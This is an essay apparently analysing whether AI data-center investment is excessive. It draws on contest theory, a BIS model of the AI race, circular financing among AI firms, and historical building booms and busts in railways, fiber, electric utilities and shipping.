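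These figures depend heavily on how much a company improves its odds by outspending its competitor. In Tullock's formula, a company that spends twice as much as its competitor is twice as likely to win. If it were four times as likely to win, two companies would together spend the full value of the prize. If it were only about 1.4 times as likely, they would spend a quarter of that value.

In contest theory, how much a company should invest depends on how much its competitors spend. For the same prize, a company should spend $25 billion if its only competitor spends $25 billion, just $16 billion if the competitor spends $64 billion, and nothing if the competitor spends $100 billion. Very large investments should therefore drive some competitors out. Contest theory does not support the stronger claim by Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, that investing heavily is the dominant choice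 for any large AI company, which means the best choice whatever the others do.

A company may keep spending longer if losing would also damage a business it already has. Suppose winning would gain it $100 billion and losing would cost it existing business worth $50 billion. The difference between winning and losing is then $150 billion, and its best response to a competitor spending $64 billion is to spend $34 billion. Directors of British railways faced a similar choice when a new line threatened their old ones. An established search or cloud company might spend more on AI than a start-up for the same reason.

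### The BIS model of the AI race

Data centers serve customers as well as helping companies compete, so *The AI investment race*, by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, compares what companies invest in a contest with what the technology's benefits would justify. In its model, companies compete over time for a few dominant positions. Each wants a larger share of the revenue and ignores the losses it causes the others, so together they invest too much.

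Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's parameters to match company accounts and deals that AI companies have disclosed. In his main estimate, which he describes as conservative, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, so about a third of the investment is excessive. Investment rises to about three times the efficient amount when demand is less elastic, meaning lower prices attract fewer extra sales.

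A simpler calculation, with five equal companies, shows why elasticity matters. The companies divide the industry's revenue in proportion to what each has invested, and total revenue is 20 times the square root of total investment, with both in billions of dollars. The industry makes the most profit when it invests $100 billion, which brings in $200 billion of revenue. At that point, another dollar of investment adds only a dollar to the industry's revenue, but the company that invests it receives $1.80, because it takes 80 cents of revenue from the other four. All five therefore keep investing until the total reaches $324 billion. Revenue is then $360 billion, and the industry's profit has fallen from $100 billion to $36 billion.

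In this example, doubling investment raises revenue by 41%, and the five companies invest 3.2 times the most profitable amount. They would invest 2.5 times that amount if doubling investment raised revenue by 74%, and 4.5 times if it raised revenue by 23%. When customers do not buy much more at lower prices, a company that expands gets most of its new revenue from competitors.

The ratio also depends on whose benefits we count. The $100 billion in the example is the best amount for the companies, but customers also gain if AI is worth more to them than they pay for it.

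| Benefits counted | Efficient investment | What five rivals invest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | $100 billion | $324 billion | 3.2 |
| Revenue, plus a customer gain half as large | $225 billion | $324 billion | 1.4 |
| Revenue, plus an equally large customer gain | $400 billion | $324 billion | 0.8 |

The companies behave the same way in every row, but their investment is more than three times too large in the first and too small in the last. Rungcharoenkitkul calls his benchmark socially efficient. BIS's annual report, which discusses a similar model, defines the surplus as the sector's total payoff minus the cost of investment. If that payoff leaves out much of what customers gain, the ratios of 1.5 and three overstate how excessive the investment is for society as a whole. The ratios could still be a good guide to how much the companies are hurting one another.

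The model also assumes that a few companies will end up with most of the market. Zhang and colleagues' data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models from many companies, partly support this. In a typical week, the ten best-selling model versions took 88% of the revenue. But a version that was among the most capable at its launch typically lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks. If no company can stay ahead for long, the prize for leading may be smaller than the companies expect.

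#### From boom to bust

Over-investment makes an industry more vulnerable to bad news. If revenue in the example came in 20% below expectations, the five companies that had invested $324 billion would lose $36 billion. An industry that had invested only $100 billion would still make a profit of $60 billion. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that the AI boom can continue only if the technology proves highly productive, and that larger booms end in more disruptive busts. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), which models how new technologies spread, also finds that over-investment makes the boom and the bust larger.

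Debt makes the losses spread from one company to another. Three companies might each own $100 billion worth of chips and owe $90 billion, $75 billion and $50 billion. If disappointing revenue reduces the value of each company's chips to $85 billion, the first company cannot repay its debt and has to sell its chips. AI chips are specialised, so most possible buyers are other AI companies, which are short of money too. If the sale pushes the value down to $70 billion, the second company also fails. The third survives unless the value falls below $50 billion. A larger boom leaves more chips to sell and often more debt to repay, so these fire sales do more damage.

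In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, the rush to get a head start makes a bust more likely and more severe. Companies that borrow and sign contracts early give up the chance to wait for better information about demand. They also use circular financing, in which a company invests in its own customer. The BIS describes hyperscalers taking shares in AI labs in exchange for the labs' commitments to buy from them.

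A cloud company might invest $10 billion in a lab that promises to spend $30 billion at its data centers, and then borrow money to build them. Both companies can expand before enough paying customers have arrived. If those customers never come, the cloud company loses its largest order and its investment in the lab at the same time, and still has to repay the loan.

Arrangements like this are common. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, found that other AI companies supplied 55% of the money invested in AI companies through deals between 2021 and 2025. In 16% of the deals between AI companies, the investor and the recipient also did business with each other, but those deals made up 46% of the money. Frost and colleagues point out that such deals can help companies secure supplies, and that an investor that already does business with a company may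 know more about it than outsiders do. Because circular deals can have these ordinary motives, they are weak evidence that the companies are racing, but they expose the companies to each other's losses whatever the motive.

Rungcharoenkitkul also maps these connections and finds that trouble at one company could spread to others through investments and debts, especially if a few companies are at the center. Concentration matters because a company that can absorb a $10 billion loss would survive the failure of one lab if it had invested $4 billion in each of five labs, but not if it had invested all $20 billion in the lab that failed. Its lenders and suppliers would then lose money too.

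This analysis may understate the danger because it relies on deals that companies have disclosed. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reports that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements pay for a growing share of AI investment. In an off-balance-sheet arrangement, a separate entity typically holds the debt, so it can be harder to see who would bear the losses.

### Why rivals may still build too little

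Rivalry can lead companies to overbuild because each ignores the harm its investment does to the others. But a company also ignores the benefits to customers that bring it no revenue. It may therefore invest too much or too little in a new product, depending on which effect is larger.

The fourth network in the first example would increase the customers' gain by 248 but reduce the other companies' profits by 432. The harm is much larger than the benefit, so the network should not exist. Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about AI models. In their data, competitors mostly took the market's growth rather than stealing existing business. A leading version does lose 96% of its revenue share within a year, and competitors' newer versions take about four-fifths of what it loses. But the market grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year, and among leading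 versions still on sale a year later, the typical one was earning about as much as before.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a new version takes profit from competitors equal to about three-quarters of what its customers gain beyond the price they pay. So if customers gain $100 million, competitors lose about $75 million. Customers and competitors together are then about $25 million better off, but the company that released the version receives none of that. If it expected to lose $10 million on the version, it would not release it, even though the total gain, after counting the company's loss, would be about $15 million. A planner who wanted to maximise the total benefit would therefore invest more in new versions than competing companies do.

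This result depends on how Zhang and colleagues model demand. They use a standard formula, logit, which assumes that a customer's individual taste for one version is unrelated to their taste for another, however similar the two are. Even a near-copy of an existing model then makes some customers noticeably better off, so the formula can overstate the benefit of another release. In their analysis, whether customers gain more than competitors lose depends only on market shares, and they did not measure the customers' gain separately.

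They also hold the companies' strategies fixed, but one company's release may push its competitors to release new versions sooner, and each may have to spend more just to keep its position. The data come from OpenRouter, whose customers can switch models very easily, while large businesses with negotiated contracts probably switch more slowly. Even on OpenRouter, leading versions lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks but did not lose share in translation.

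There is better evidence that customers have gained from the competition. The price of AI of a given quality on the marketplace fell by about 70% a year, mostly because companies released new models. They rarely cut the price of old ones. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri likewise treat the hope of taking the whole market as an important incentive to invest in AGI research, even though it can also start a dangerous race. Without that hope, companies might do too little research.

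Zhang and colleagues' finding covers investment in models, and they treat hardware as a separate asset with a different lifespan. Labs could therefore be releasing too few new models while hyperscalers build too many data centers. The paper's demand formula assigns a benefit to each new version, which would be smaller for data centers because they offer customers less variety than models do. But data centers also have lower set-up costs relative to their size, so duplicating them wastes less. Whether hyperscalers overbuild probably depends more on how early they commit, how much they borrow, and how much of the market they expect the leader to win.

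## Can firms overbuild without rivalry?

A company with no competitors can still build too much if customers want less than it expected. In railways and fiber, companies were competing and misjudging demand at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to the overbuilding. Economists have tried to separate the two with models, an experiment and data from shipping.

### Learning the size of a market by building

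In Barbarino and Jovanovic's model, nobody knows how many customers a new market has. Each customer wants one unit a year and will pay the same price as the others. As long as demand exceeds capacity, companies sell everything they can produce and learn only that the market is at least as big as what they have built. Once capacity passes the number of customers, the price collapses and building stops.

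Whether companies grow more optimistic as a market expands depends on what they believe about markets in general. In the 2007 version of their paper, Barbarino and Jovanovic say that optimism rises if most new markets are duds and only a few become large. Suppose half of all markets that reach any given size go on to reach twice that size. Of 100 markets that reach size 1, 50 would reach size 2, 25 would reach size 4 and 10 would reach size 10. The chance that a market will support one more unit therefore rises as units sell, from 50% at size 1 to 75% at size 3 and 91% at size 10.

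Existing capacity also becomes more valuable, even though it earns no more than before. If a unit earns $1 a year, investors value a dollar due next year at 90 cents, and the market has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, the unit is worth about $5.30. If the chance of collapse is 1%, it is worth about $9.20. Share prices can therefore rise for years while earnings per unit stay flat, without investors making a mistake.

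The model must also assume that each unit of capacity costs more when the industry builds more in a year. Otherwise, companies would respond to a safer market by adding capacity in bigger steps until the risk of a crash was as high as before, and share prices would not rise. Under this assumption, building and share prices rise together until capacity exceeds demand.

In Barbarino and Jovanovic's model, companies overbuild without racing each other. Each is too small to affect the price, and none gains by building before its competitors. But construction has to take time for companies to overbuild by much, because otherwise a falling price would stop them before they had added much excess capacity. They give the example of the Empire State Building, which its owners commissioned shortly before the crash of 1929 and which stood largely vacant until the Second World War.

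The model also implies that telecom capacity grew too slowly before 2000, given what people knew at the time, because the whole industry learns about the size of the market from each expansion, but the company that pays for the expansion gets no reward for that information. In the model, customers also keep using the network after the price collapses, so much of what investors lose goes to customers, and only the capacity beyond the size of the market is excessive for society as a whole.

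To fit the model to telecoms, Barbarino and Jovanovic used data for 1971–2001 on listed American companies, including broadcasters and cable television, with sales as a proxy for capacity. They chose the model's numbers to match averages for the period, such as share prices of almost 18 times earnings. The simulated sales and share prices follow the real ones fairly well but grow too slowly during the boom of the late 1990s. The model does not predict the date of the crash, which they set at 2000. They put the implied chance of a crash at about 4% a year, but the averages they report give only about 1% when put into their formula. The industry's chance of getting from 1972 to 1999 without a crash was about one in three if the yearly risk was 4%, and about three in four if it was 1%.

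The model fits fiber especially badly. Companies in the model become optimistic because they keep selling everything they can produce. Fiber carriers had warnings that these companies never get. In 2000, the carriers had lit only a minority of their fiber, and the price of bandwidth had been falling for years. The model is good evidence that sensible companies can overbuild without a race, but it is a weak explanation of why fiber carriers overbuilt.

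### Managers in a simulated market

Real managers may also be worse at planning than the companies in the model. In *Explaining Capacity Overshoot and Price War* (Langley, Paich and Sterman, 1998), 271 people, mostly MBA students and some mid-career executives, each ran a simulated company that sold a new product against one computer-controlled competitor. Every quarter for ten simulated years, they set a price, a marketing budget and a capacity target. Capacity took a year on average to adjust to the target. Demand grew quickly as customers told other people about the product, then fell once most people who wanted it had bought it. Each person played five times, in different markets and against different competitors.

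The researchers compared the players' profits with those of a simple rule. The rule aimed for half the market, assumed that recent growth would continue, and charged a fixed markup, plus more when orders piled up. It was certain to miss the peak in demand, yet players beat it in only 17.9% of games. The share of players who beat it rose from 4.8% in the first game to 26.5% in the fourth, then fell to 3.1% in the fifth.

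Players had particular trouble with delays. When orders outran capacity and customers had to wait, the best response was to raise the price. Players on average lowered it slightly, apparently to make up for the slow service, but a lower price attracts more orders and lengthens the wait. They were also slow to adjust capacity. When the backlog rose by 1% relative to capacity, the simple rule raised its capacity target by about 2.4%, while a sample of the MBA students raised theirs by about 0.2%.

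The competitor's behavior had little effect on how often players did badly. When the competitor set its price from its own costs and ignored the player, 16.2% of players beat the rule, compared with 19.2% when it cut its price aggressively to win 75% of the market. Measured against the rule's profit, players' losses were much larger against the aggressive competitor, but the rule earned very little in some of those games, which exaggerates the difference. So an aggressive competitor probably made mistakes more expensive but did not cause them. The experiment had no version without a competitor, and players could not go bankrupt, which may have made them less careful than real managers.

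Players chose their own strategies, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of trying to grow fast. Sterman, Henderson and colleagues isolated it in *Getting Big Too Fast* by simulating two companies that both forecast demand by extending recent growth. An aggressive company cut prices to try to win at least 80% of the market. A cautious one aimed for half, and accepted less if it expected too much capacity. Growing fast had an advantage, because a company's unit costs fell by 30% each time its total past production doubled.

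When the companies could change their capacity instantly, being aggressive was more profitable whatever the other company did. When capacity took a year on average to adjust, aggression was still more profitable in a market that peaked after about 20 years, but in one that peaked after about six, each company did better by being cautious. An aggressive company facing a cautious one in the faster market ended up with costs 57% below its competitor's. But when demand fell, it was using less than half its capacity, and it lost more money than its low costs could make up.

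This kind of forecast is riskier when construction takes longer. Suppose orders have been doubling every year and have reached 100. A company that needs one year to build will plan for 200, and a company that needs two years will plan for 400. If orders level off at 150, the first company has 50 units of excess capacity and the second has 250.

Most of the simulations also assumed that each company soon learned its competitor's building plans, including unannounced ones. When Sterman and colleagues made those plans harder to see, the aggressive strategy failed even with much milder errors in forecasting demand.

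Their real-world example is JDS Uniphase, which made equipment for fiber networks and had few serious rivals. It expanded quickly in the late 1990s as orders accumulated, and did not expect the collapse in demand. It cut more than 23,000 jobs, or 81% of its workforce, and lost roughly $60 billion between 2001 and 2003. It had grown partly through acquisitions, so the loss doesn't measure how much excess capacity it built. Its customers were also competing fiercely with one another, so a company with few rivals can still be hurt by competition among the companies it supplies.

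### Forgetting that competitors will build

Companies can also overbuild because they pay too little attention to their competitors. Greenwood and Hanson (2015) studied dry bulk cargo ships in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*. When ships were earning a lot, their prices rose and owners ordered more of them, but the returns that followed were low. To explain this, Greenwood and Hanson estimated a model in which owners overestimate how long changes in demand will last and underestimate how many ships other owners will order in response. The model could account for the evidence only if it included both mistakes.

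If trade needs ten more ships and each of 20 owners expects only five others to order one, a new ship looks profitable to every owner, because there would still be a shortage. All 20 then order one, and the market ends up with ten ships too many, even if every owner was right about demand.

This mistake requires competitors, but it is nearly the opposite of a race. In a race, a company builds to preempt competitors it expects to build, whereas these shipowners build because they expect most of their competitors not to. Publishing everyone's orders would help the shipowners but could make a race worse. Britain's traffic takers made the same mistake when they forecast each railway's revenue as if nobody would build the others.

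L'Huillier, Lopez and Singh (2025), in *A Behavioral Foundation for the Investment Wedge*, model the same mistake across a whole economy. In their model, companies invest too much after good news about productivity because each underestimates how much the others will invest. They then invest too little for a while as they correct the mistake. Share prices rise during the boom, and low returns follow. The model starts from the assumption that companies neglect their competitors, so it is evidence about the mistake's consequences but not about how common it is.

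### Monopolies that built ahead of demand

American electric utilities overbuilt in the 1970s even though most had a monopoly in their area. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year for decades, doubling every ten years, and a large power plant could take about that long to plan and build. After the oil shock of 1973, demand grew by only 2–3% a year. A utility that built for ten years of 7% growth and got 2.5% would end up with about 50% more capacity than it needed.

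The utilities cancelled about 100 planned nuclear reactors, some after construction had started. In Washington State, a group of public utilities planned five reactors and finished one. In 1983 the group defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the others.

Regulation contributed to the overbuilding, along with bad forecasts. Regulators usually let private utilities charge enough to earn a set return on the money they had invested, so a utility could raise its profits by building more. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson had described this incentive in 1962. Customers could not switch to another supplier, and they paid for some of the excess through their bills. The utilities are therefore clear evidence that companies can overbuild without rivals, but an unregulated monopoly that had to bear its own losses would probably have been more careful.

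### What a single builder would have avoided

Container shipping provides an estimate of how much a single owner would have built. Shipping lines ordered many new ships during the trade boom of the mid-2000s. Ships take two to four years to arrive, so many were delivered after the 2008 financial crisis, when there was too little cargo to fill them. *Learning and Investment under Demand Uncertainty in Container Shipping* (Jeon, 2017) models the companies' decisions from 2006 to 2014. In the best-fitting model, companies judge how demand behaves from past experience and give a ten-year-old observation only 45% as much weight as the latest one, so a few good years make them too optimistic.

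Jeon then recalculated investment for a single owner with the same beliefs, and for companies that knew how demand really tends to rise and fall but didn't know the crisis was coming. The table sets investment in the original model at 100. Jeon's results imply the bottom right figure.

| | Companies compete | One owner decides |
|---|---|---|
| They learn from past experience | 100 | 66 |
| They know how demand tends to behave | 83 | About 61 |

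If one owner had made all the shipping companies' decisions, investment would have been about a third lower, even with the same misjudgments of demand. Better knowledge of demand would have reduced investment by 17% among competing companies but by only about 7% under a single owner, so rivalry and mistaken forecasts each increased the other's effect on investment. When demand was strong, companies became too optimistic and also had the most reason to order ships before their competitors did.

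Some of the investment that a single owner would have avoided was worthwhile, because a monopolist also builds less to keep prices high. Jeon estimates that under a monopoly, customers on the route between Asia and Europe would have lost half their gains. The companies would have gained more than those customers lost, but the calculation leaves out customers on other routes, so it may overstate the benefits of a monopoly.

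A railway company with no rivals in the 1840s would have had no reason to build links just to protect its main lines from a neighbor. It would also have been less likely to count the same passengers more than once in its forecasts. But it could easily have shared the general belief in direct lines between big cities, and so built lines in the wrong places.

In the fiber boom, a single company carrying all internet traffic could have put all its strands in one trench on each route. It could also have checked the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days against its own records. Competing carriers could believe the claim partly because each saw only its own share of the traffic.

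Companies that share a market also have less reason to pay for good forecasts, which is how *A game of competitive investment* explains why they so often neglect to study demand. If a study costs $10 million and would save the industry $30 million, a company that had the whole market would pay for it, but a company with a fifth of the market might save only $6 million and would not.

Even a careful monopolist that had already laid its cables would have had far too much fiber once better equipment let each fiber carry far more data. But it would have lost less money than competitors would have. If competing companies have built 110 units for 100 customers, they may cut prices until all 110 units are nearly worthless. A single owner can leave ten units idle and keep charging all 100 customers the old price.

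## How often do such booms end in busts, and what is left afterwards?

The railway and fiber booms are famous largely because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often booms end that way. In Milken Institute's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (2026), a panel named after Charles Kindleberger's history of financial crises, the journalist James Mackintosh noted that Kindleberger defined bubbles as ones that popped, which is "a bit self-fulfilling". According to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026), the BIS likened the AI boom to those in canals, railroads and the internet, which ended with falling investment and recessions. This comparison has the same weakness, because one could list several busts whether such endings were common or rare.

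### Technologies with and without bubbles

Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, avoided this problem by choosing technologies before looking for bubbles. They studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, drawn from earlier research on long waves of economic growth. For each, they read newspapers of the time to learn how people expected to make money from it, and checked whether share prices had risen and fallen sharply. They then tested their conclusions on 30 later technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery.

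Only some technologies had bubbles. Radio had a clear boom and bust, and television and the telephone had weaker ones. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in insulin, despite its dramatic effect on children's health.

*Bubbles and Crashes*, by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, identifies four conditions that make a bubble more likely: nobody knows which companies will profit from the technology, or how; investors can buy shares in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on it; a persuasive story convinces people that it will succeed; and many inexperienced investors have access to the market.

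Uncertainty about which company will win can raise share prices across an industry. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each company's shareholders think it has a 40% chance of winning. Shareholders would pay up to $40 billion for each company, or $200 billion for all five, which is twice what the market is worth. Speculators had less to disagree about with the telephone after the Supreme Court upheld Alexander Graham Bell's patents, because only one company could profit.

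Early electric lighting suggests that bubbles also depend on how easily investors can buy and sell shares. In 1879 Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with twelve arc lamps, and the city's business elite financed his company privately. Its shares rarely traded, and Cleveland had no bubble. In London, investors in a company that used Brush's system had two weeks to pay for their shares, and the stock exchange listed small companies. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. That May, the London company lost £600,000 of its market value in three days.

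However, part of Goldfarb and Kirsch's result follows from their definition. They call a rise and fall in prices a bubble only if inexperienced investors were arriving and people were telling a recognisable story about the technology, so every bubble must meet those two conditions. Their evidence on uncertainty is more informative. The conditions also pointed to bubbles in some technologies that never had one.

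*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) defined bubbles by prices alone. It tested the shares of the companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, and found bubbles in 73% of cases. Yet the shares beat the market between the beginning and the end of the bubble. For example, if a share rises from $100 to $300 in a bubble and then falls to $130 while the rest of the market stays flat, someone who held it throughout has made 30%, but someone who bought at the top has lost 57%.

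### Three busts in every four building booms

The largest count of such booms comes from William Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. It found some 200 booms that required physical construction or manufacturing capacity, including British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s (Warren and Gildea, 2026, *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*). Three in four ended in a bust, and share prices in those busts fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

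The similarity between Gildea's three in four and Sorescu and colleagues' 73% is a coincidence. Gildea measured the share of building booms that ended in busts, whereas Sorescu and colleagues measured the share of innovations that had bubbles. About 150 busts among nearly 800 technologies would be fewer than one in five. The three-in-four rate applies only once a building boom is under way, as it is in AI.

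The rate also depends on what counts as a boom and a bust, and Warren and Gildea's summary defines neither. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, shares in Bell's telephone company rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, fell to $150 by the summer of 1884, and then recovered to $200–230 by late 1889. They fell 49% from their peak in little more than a year but gained about half over the whole period, so whether this counts as a bust can depend on which dates are compared. A three-year limit can also understate a bust. British railway shares took almost five years to fall 66% from their 1845 peak, so a three-year window would include only part of the decline.

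Missing cases could bias the rate in either direction. If the list left out 50 booms that levelled off quietly, the true rate would be 60% instead of 75%. If it left out 50 forgotten failures, the true rate would be 80%. Quiet successes are easy to overlook. Many dot-coms survived, for example, contrary to the common belief that nearly all of them failed. According to strategy+business, 55% of nearly 2,000 business-to-business online marketplaces that opened during the dot-com boom were still active at least two years after the stock market's low in September 2002. In a random sample of companies that had sought venture capital in 1999, 48% survived for five years. Many of these survivors may never have repaid their investors.

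The 200 booms are also not fully independent, because one financial crash can end several at once. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America fell from $568 in September 1929 to $15 in 1932, but the Dow Jones average also lost nearly 90% of its value. A study that counts radio, aircraft and electric power as three separate busts in those years is partly counting the same crash three times.

Share prices can fall steeply after a boom even if investors acted sensibly. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models a technology that at first matters to only a small part of the economy, so investors can protect themselves by owning other things. If the whole economy then adopts the technology, its disappointments hurt everyone, and investors demand a higher return for the risk. For example, if a company will earn an average of $1 a share every year forever, investors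 who want a 5% return will pay $20 a share, and those who want 10% will pay $10. The price can therefore halve without any change in expected profits. Pástor and Veronesi conclude that people can observe these apparent bubbles afterwards but cannot predict them, and they find support for the model in data on American railroads and the internet.

Three in four is therefore a reasonable starting point for the chance of a large fall in share prices, but it is very uncertain and doesn't help much with timing. Goldfarb said in a 2019 interview, Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, that a bubble was certainly forming in machine learning, the technology behind today's AI. Investment has since grown enormously. Warren and Gildea point out that AI shares two traits with past busts, because investors can buy shares in companies focused on AI and outsiders, many of them lenders, are paying for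 much of the construction. However, they also point out that AI companies have not so far built ahead of paying customers.

### What happened to the half-built lines and the spare fiber?

Companies may keep building after a crash because they have already spent so much that finishing will cost less than the completed project is worth. For example, a railway line might cost £1 million to build but be worth only £500,000 when it opens. A company that learns this after spending £600,000 should finish the line, because it will spend another £400,000 and get something worth £500,000. If it has spent only £100,000, it should stop, because finishing would cost £900,000.

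British railway companies did much the same, so their spending in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845. They could more easily abandon lines they had barely begun. The public was left with a much larger network, but its owners were disappointed. In 1855, as Odlyzko recounts, *The Economist* wrote that the railways were an honour to the country mechanically, but that "commercially, they are great failures".

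Fiber construction fell faster than railway construction had, because railway shareholders were legally required to keep paying instalments, while fiber carriers relied on lenders and new investors who could refuse. Carriers also had little reason to buy equipment to light fiber that nobody needed, so the equipment maker JDS Uniphase cut most of its workforce. How long building continues after a crash therefore depends on how much money investors have already committed and how close the projects are to completion.

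#### New owners

Bankruptcy gets rid of a network's debts, but the network usually keeps running. Suppose a carrier spent $1 billion on a network that earns $60 million a year after running costs, and it owes $80 million a year in interest. The carrier goes bankrupt, and another company buys the network for $300 million. The buyer earns 20% a year, so it keeps the network open. It could cut its prices until the network earned only $30 million and still make 10%. That would put more pressure on competitors that paid full price for their own networks.

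Buyers got fiber networks for a small fraction of their cost. In 2003 Cincinnati Bell agreed to sell the Broadwing network for $129 million, about 4% of the $3.2 billion it had paid for the network's builder in 1999. The same year, a Singapore company paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had reported more than $22 billion in assets when it went bankrupt.

Most of the competing networks eventually came under one owner. Level 3 survived the crash and in 2003 bought Genuity, which had taken over GTE's network. It bought the successor to Williams in 2005, Broadwing in 2007 and Global Crossing in 2011. CenturyLink, which had started as a local phone company, bought Qwest in 2011 and Level 3 in 2017. It then owned the successors to six of the seven national networks announced by the end of 1999, all except Enron's.

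British railways merged too, but competition between them lasted much longer. Parliament combined about 120 companies into four in 1923. Customers can lose some of what they gain from a bust when companies merge, because a company that owns two parallel networks has no reason to make them compete on price.

#### How long the surplus lasted

Transatlantic cables give a rough idea of how long a surplus can last. After the Apollo cable opened in 2003, no company opened another until Hibernia Express in 2015. In about 2002, companies had lit less than a quarter of the existing cables' potential capacity. If lit capacity had doubled every year, they would have lit the rest in little more than two years. The gap lasted twelve years largely because better equipment at the ends of the old cables let them carry much more data than their builders had expected.

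Ahamed writes in Fortune (2026) that the fiber network built on land in 1995–2000 provided the backbone of the modern internet. This is true of the network as a whole but not of every strand. If Odlyzko is right that carriers never lit much of the fiber from around 2000, part of the surplus became obsolete without being used. The trenches and pipes stayed useful longer because companies could pull newer fiber through them.

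### Did the public gain from the busts?

Some economists think manias can benefit the public even when investors lose money. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, cites estimates that a company's research typically returns 10–15% a year to the company but 40–85% to the whole economy, because other companies build on it. A company whose investors require 12% would reject a project that returned 8% to the company and 50% to the economy. In a mania, investors copy one another's early successes and fund such projects anyway. They lose money in the crash, but the technology remains. Morck suggests that economies whose institutions encourage occasional manias may have prospered for this reason. He doubts that governments could encourage such research better, because officials are poor at choosing which research to fund and companies exploit patent law.

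Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating American companies kept 3.7% of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001, while the rest went to everyone else. There is some evidence that bubbles pay for innovation. Sorescu and colleagues found that companies typically raised new share capital during bubbles, and raised more in larger ones. Hirano, Kishi and Toda (2025) present a model in which a stock bubble and innovation reinforce each other. In the model, the bubble must eventually burst, but output and wages remain permanently higher because the technology has improved in the meantime.

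These arguments apply better to research than to construction. A company that invents a better way to send light through glass creates knowledge that others can use, but a company that digs a seventh trench beside six others adds much less. The arguments also hold only if the extra research that a mania funds is valuable, and high average returns do not prove that. Morck reports estimates that the economy-wide return on listed American companies' research fell from the mid-1990s as capital flooded in. But the return remained well above the cost of capital, which supports his view that companies were still doing too little research.

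Investors' losses are a poor measure of what a bust costs the public. Around 2000, European phone companies spent on the order of €100 billion on licences to use radio spectrum for mobile phones, roughly as much as American companies spent on long-distance fiber. Odlyzko counts these as the two biggest real investment disasters of the internet bubble. But governments received the licence payments and could spend them on something else, while the fiber money paid for labor and materials that nobody could get back.

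Whether a boom was worthwhile also depends on what would have happened without it. The table compares two imaginary railway networks that provide the same service at the same fares. The orderly one costs 25% less to build, which is Casson's estimate of how much a better-planned British network would have saved. All other figures are invented and leave out running costs.

| | Network built in a mania | Orderly network |
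|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £100 million | £75 million |
| What the service is worth to users | £130 million | £130 million |
| What users pay | £60 million | £60 million |
| Users' gain | £70 million | £70 million |
| Investors' loss | £40 million | £15 million |
| Total gain to the public | £30 million | £55 million |

The mania leaves the public £30 million better off than having no railways would, but £25 million worse off than a well-planned network would. Defenders of bubbles usually make the first comparison and critics the second, so both can be right about the same network.

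A mania might still be better if the orderly network would have come much later, and it is clearly better if the alternative was no network at all. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the orderly network's £55 million gain would have to come more than twelve years later to be worth less than the mania's £30 million. The orderly network could therefore arrive a decade late and still be the better choice.

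The historians Harford consulted were skeptical that Britain's bubbles had been good for the country. William Quinn said Britain got a very inefficiently designed rail network, which still causes problems, because it funded its railways through a bubble rather than through central planning, as in much of Europe. Odlyzko thought it debatable whether the public gained more from the 1860s mania than investors lost, although patient investors in the 1830s did eventually profit. Quinn's comparison holds only if British planners would have done well, which Odlyzko doubted in his response to Casson.

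The argument that the bubble was beneficial is weaker for fiber. Customers got cheap bandwidth, but the fiber already in the ground in 1997 could have provided most of it with new equipment. An orderly build-out would have needed far fewer trenches and would not have kept customers waiting.

A bust can also hurt people who never invested. Quinn told Harford that a bubble does limited damage when banks stay out of it, as he thinks they did in the 1840s. Morck likewise links serious downturns to large increases in borrowing beforehand. The technology can suffer too. After London's electric lighting bubble, the gas companies helped push a law through Parliament that slowed the spread of electric light. Goldfarb and Kirsch write that London remained dark well into the 1890s, when New York and Paris already had electric light. The gas companies might have won such a law even without the bubble,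 but Cleveland had financed the same lamps without one.

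## Is AI compute being built ahead of demand?

Five American companies build most of the world's large AI data centers: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their capital spending was $381 billion in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was expected to reach about $755 billion for 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Late in 2026, customers wanted more computing capacity than the companies could supply. It is much less certain that customers will pay for everything the companies have ordered for the next two years.

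### The size of the boom

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion implied by their January plans, and told investors to expect more in 2027. Forecasts for that year range from about $870 billion, a consensus figure for the five largest cloud companies, to Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $1,090 billion.

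How the boom compares with earlier ones depends on what each estimate counts.

| What the estimate counts | Share of a year's national output |
|---|---|
| Five AI builders' capital spending, 2025 (Wachter and Wachter) | 1.2% |
| The same, 2026 forecast | 2.4% |
| The same, 2027 estimate | 3.4% |
| American computers, telecoms equipment and data center shells, third quarter of 2026 (Klein) | 2.5% |
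| American telecoms investment at its late-1990s peak (Wachter and Wachter) | About 1.5% |
| American internet and telecoms investment at its peak (Parekh) | 1.1% |
| American railroads at their peak (Parekh) | 2.2% |
| British railway construction, 1847 (Campbell and Turner) | 6.7% |

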